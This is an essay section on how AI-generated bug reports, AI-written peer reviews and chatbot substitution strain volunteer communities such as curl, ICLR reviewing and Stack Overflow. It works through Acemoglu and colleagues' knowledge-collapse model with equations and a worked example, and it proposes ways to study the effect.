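The best-known example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay rewards to anyone who reported a real security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. By then, many reports were written by AI and described flaws that didn't exist. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg explained that the project would stop paying rewards at the end of January 2026 because the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from over 15 per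 cent to under 5 per cent, and disproving the rest was taking a mental toll.

When the share of reports that are real falls from 15 to 5 per cent, the work behind each real flaw triples. If each report takes three people an hour each, the team goes from spending about 20 hours of work per real flaw to spending 60. A person who enjoys fixing software now spends most of that time showing strangers that they are wrong, and some of the strangers may only be pasting the replies back into a chatbot.

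A better AI model would write fewer false reports, but the team maintaining the software wouldn't necessarily have less work, because someone has to read each correct report and then repair the flaw. Fifty correct reports in a week would be good for the software's users in the long run but miserable for a team that can repair only five flaws in that time.

Peer review has a similar problem, although there the volunteers themselves are using AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. It estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of them in full. Detectors make mistakes, and a reviewer may have worked out the criticisms before asking a chatbot to write them up. But a reviewer who didn't read the paper has passed a day's work on to others. The authors must answer objections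 that no person holds, and the editor must work out which reviews to ignore.

The damage to goodwill may come later. Researchers review partly because others review for them, and an author who has spent a week answering a review written by a chatbot has less reason to read the next stranger's paper with care. One careless review therefore harms more than the evaluation of one paper, although the ICLR figures can't show whether anyone has stopped reviewing because of it. Requiring reviewers to disclose AI use might not help much, since Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that people who admit using it are trusted less.

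AI can add to the reviewing work of paid developers too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Quality held up by that measure, but there were twice as many changes to review.

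Whether a doubling matters depends on how much spare time the reviewers have. If a team can review 10 changes a week and receives 8, it keeps up. If it receives 16, the backlog grows by 6 every week and reaches 60 after ten weeks. A firm can hire another reviewer or order people to spend more time on reviews, but volunteers can stop reviewing, and the backlog then grows faster for those who remain.

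### When nobody needs the help

People may also leave shared work even when no one has deceived or overloaded them. Hobbyists used to spend years rebuilding the source code of old video games from the finished programs. The work suits AI because a computer can check whether the rebuilt code produces the original game. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that decomp.dev, a site for these projects, was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

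If the only aim was to recover the code, a better method has overtaken the hobbyists, and people who want the code may suffer no epistemic harm. But members also taught one another how the programs worked, and newcomers could become experts by contributing. People don't gain that understanding just by having code that matches the original. However, the site's announcement is one group's account of its own ending, and some members may have moved elsewhere.

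*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) gives an early causal estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Because activity might have fallen anyway, the paper compares Stack Overflow with similar forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early versions were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these forums.

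The number of new questions has kept falling since that estimate. By December 2025 users were posting fewer than 4,000 a month, compared with about 200,000 at the site's peak in 2014.

Many of the missing questions may be no loss. If beginners ask a chatbot how to sort a list instead of posting a question that others have already answered, the public record loses nothing and volunteers have less tedious work. But the decline seems to go beyond repetitive questions. In the 2024 study, experienced users cut back about as much as inexperienced ones, and readers rated the remaining posts no more highly than before. Average quality should have risen if only the repetitive questions had disappeared.

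Something similar may be happening at Wikipedia. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite research by Lyu and colleagues which found that people read and write fewer articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. In this case the volunteers simply have fewer readers to write for, and nobody has mistreated them.

### How good advice could wear away shared knowledge

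Acemoglu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explore where this could lead. Suppose an engineer tracks down a rare fault in a program. The engineer gets a working system, while a public explanation of the fault would mostly help other people. In the model, people learn for their own benefit, and some of what they learn reaches the public as a by-product.

Each person has to correctly judge both general knowledge, which is the same for everybody (such as how a disease works), and the particulars of their own situation (such as a patient's symptoms). Knowing the symptoms doesn't help a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

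The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is higher when a person's estimates tend to be closer to the truth. Let *X* be the precision of the community's general knowledge and *Y* the precision of what one person knows about their own situation. With the notation simplified, *Y* has three parts:

*Y* = *s* + *pe* + *A*

Here *s* is what the person knows without trying, *e* is the effort they put into learning, *p* is how much they learn from each unit of effort, and *A* is the accuracy of the AI system's personal advice. Effort costs the person *e*^α/α, where α is a number greater than 1. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained them:

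*e*^(α−1) = *p* × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*)

*G*(*X*) is the chance of getting the general question right, and *g*(*Y*) is how much a little extra precision would improve the chance of getting the personal question right. The model multiplies them because success requires getting both questions right, so better general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile. Good AI advice makes effort less worthwhile because it raises *Y*, and someone who is already nearly sure about their own situation gains little by studying it further.

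So far the AI system has only helped, because people put in less effort when it suits them. The trouble lies in what happens to the next group of people, who inherit this much general knowledge:

*X*(next) = 1 ÷ [1/(*X* + *Pe*) + *D*]

*P* is how much everyone's effort adds to general knowledge, and *D* is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date as new diseases or programming languages appear. If effort falls, less new knowledge replaces what goes out of date, so general knowledge declines. That makes effort less worthwhile, and the next group learns still less.

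A community with no general knowledge stays that way, because effort brings no benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues call this state knowledge collapse. Whether a community with very little knowledge reaches it depends on α. When *X* is tiny, keeping it steady requires effort proportional to *X*², but people choose effort proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α−1)). If α is below 1.25, that power is greater than 2, so as *X* falls, people's effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

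This example shows what AI adds, using the illustrative values α = 1.2, *s* = 1, *p* = 4, *P* = 100 and *D* = 0.25, with success worth 1. The last column subtracts the cost of effort from the value of success.

| AI advice | Success rate when AI arrives | Success rate in the long run | Long-run benefit after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0.65 |
| Moderately accurate (*A* = 0.5) | 73% | 69% | 0.67 |
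| More accurate (*A* = 1) | 78% | 0% | 0 |

With moderately accurate advice, people in the long run succeed slightly less often than they did without AI, but they save enough effort to be better off overall. More accurate advice helps more at first, raising people's chance of being right about their own situation from 76 to about 85 per cent. By the third period, however, they succeed less often than they would have without AI, and by the tenth their success rate has fallen to 51 per cent because they no longer know enough to use the advice, even though it is as accurate as before.

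This pattern matches the general result that Acemoglu and colleagues prove. As advice becomes more accurate, a community must start with more knowledge to keep that knowledge from collapsing. Beyond some level of accuracy, it collapses however much the community starts with. People are best off with advice of intermediate accuracy.

### What the collapse depends on

The result holds only if people cut their effort sharply when the return on it falls. With α at 1.25, a 10 per cent fall in the return on extra effort reduces that effort by 34 per cent, and complete collapse requires an even stronger response. If α is 2 in the example, the same fall reduces extra effort by only 10 per cent. The more accurate system then lowers the long-run chance of getting the general question right from 94.2 to 93.6 per cent, a drop that hardly anyone would notice.

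Real people probably vary a great deal. According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, AI would erode collective knowledge in professions with mandatory training but not eliminate it. Medical students have to pass anatomy however good the software is, while hobbyists who rebuild games can quit at any time.

The model also leaves out intellectual benevolence, the motive of wanting other people's inquiries to go well. In the model, each person's contribution to the common stock is too small to benefit them, and they don't care whether it benefits anyone else. Yet people wrote detailed answers on Stack Overflow long after they had solved their own problems. Such people would keep contributing when the private return fell, so including them in the model would make collapse harder to reach. But AI-written reports and fake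 accounts could deceive and overload these contributors until they lose heart. If they then acted like the self-interested people in the model, its prediction would become more accurate.

Another assumption is that AI supplies only personal advice and adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this by letting AI either improve how people share what they know or generate new data. Public knowledge still declines unless these effects are strong, although when AI generates data, some public knowledge survives even in the worst outcome. The original assumption is less realistic than it was in February 2026, because AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved. It remains closer to the truth for knowledge that someone has to gather on the spot, such as how a new drug affects patients in an ordinary clinic.

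The model's strict division between general and personal knowledge also matters, because it means a patient gains nothing from excellent personal advice if the general knowledge has gone. A real patient, though, can take the right drug on a machine's advice and recover without anyone nearby understanding the disease. The patient then depends on the machine for general knowledge too, and nobody may notice when that knowledge goes out of date.

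Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in their model, a planner could protect general knowledge by deliberately making AI advice less precise. The MIT Stone Center describes a temporary ban on such advice, to let general knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. This would certainly do epistemic harm to people who need advice now, and a doctor could hardly justify deliberately inaccurate software to a patient. The policy is meant to prevent a collapse of knowledge, but the likelihood of that collapse depends on quantities nobody has measured.

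Their other conclusion is easier to accept. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always make people better off and reduce the risk of collapse. In the example, doubling *P* keeps the long-run success rate with the more accurate system at about 60 per cent instead of letting it fall to zero. This supports spending money on public forums and open archives even if the danger turns out to be small.

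### Other causes, and AI that lightens the work

Stack Overflow's decline began years before ChatGPT. Users had long complained that moderators closed questions too quickly and treated beginners harshly, and many programmers had moved to private chat groups. The 2024 comparison with other forums partly separates AI's effect from these other causes, but only for the first six months, so we can't use it to determine how much of the later fall AI caused. A site that has lost a quarter of its questions may lose its remaining experts simply because they have fewer questions to answer.

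The cash reward at curl was part of the problem because it gave people a reason to send in a hundred doubtful reports in the hope that one would pay, and AI let them write those reports with almost no effort. Ending the reward removed that reason without banning AI, but it also meant that honest researchers could no longer earn anything by reporting real flaws. The security team kept working, so the volunteers changed the terms of their help rather than leaving. At ICLR, rapid growth in submissions had put reviewers under pressure before chatbots could write a plausible review.

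AI has also helped the same communities. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg describes how Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, used AI tools to search curl's code and sent the project a long list of possible faults. The team made about 50 fixes as a result. The list was useful partly because of the tools, but also because Rogers knew enough to pass on findings worth reading.

A randomised experiment at the previous year's ICLR points the same way. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) had an AI system read thousands of reviews and privately suggest improvements to the reviewers, for instance where a comment was vague. Twenty-seven per cent of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative, and reviewers selected for the feedback later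 had longer discussions with authors. The AI system gave these reviewers slightly more to do, and they seem to have become more engaged with the work. Acemoglu and colleagues mention an example from paid work, in which AI helped customer service agents by giving them background on the problems they were handling.

In each of these cases, a person stayed responsible for what reached other people. The effect of AI on volunteers depends heavily on who has to check the work. When AI writes the whole review or report, the sender saves time, but somebody else has to find the mistakes. The same model could instead help the sender find those mistakes first, which would leave the recipient with less to do.

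### Following the people who contribute

When a forum's totals fall, its volunteers may have lost heart or its users may have found answers elsewhere, and researchers can't tell which from the totals alone. They would learn more by following individual contributors for several years across many projects, some heavily exposed to AI-written material and some hardly at all. For each person, they would need to know how many requests came in, what share were worthless, how many the person answered, and when the person last contributed. They should also ask those who leave why they left.

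The three explanations predict different patterns. If deception drives people out, regular contributors should leave soon after learning of fake accounts, even if their workload hasn't grown. If overload drives them out, they should leave when their queues grow, and some should return when a filter shortens those queues. If people are no longer needed, the number of questions should fall first and the number of answers later, with few complaints.

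Experiments could separate these effects more cleanly. A group of software projects could agree to screen incoming reports with AI, each starting in a different, randomly chosen month, and measure whether maintainers stay longer and give newcomers fuller answers. The trial would require several projects to share their records, so it offers a modest case for Fleisher and Šešelja's duty to join forces. It should also count the reports of real flaws that the screening rejected.

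Testing the collapse model requires different evidence. Researchers could give some programmers a better AI assistant than others, again at random, and measure how much they study, how many solutions they explain in public, and whether they can still solve a general problem without the assistant. This would give a first estimate of how sharply effort responds to better AI, which is the estimate most needed to test the model.

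Researchers should focus on problems that are too new for the assistant to have learned from old public answers. Suppose a widely used program changes and thousands of people run into the same fault. If somebody still explains the cause in public within a few days, people are still adding to shared knowledge, even if few of them post on Stack Overflow. If each person's assistant finds a fix privately and nobody publishes an explanation, the next person or model will have to work it out from scratch.
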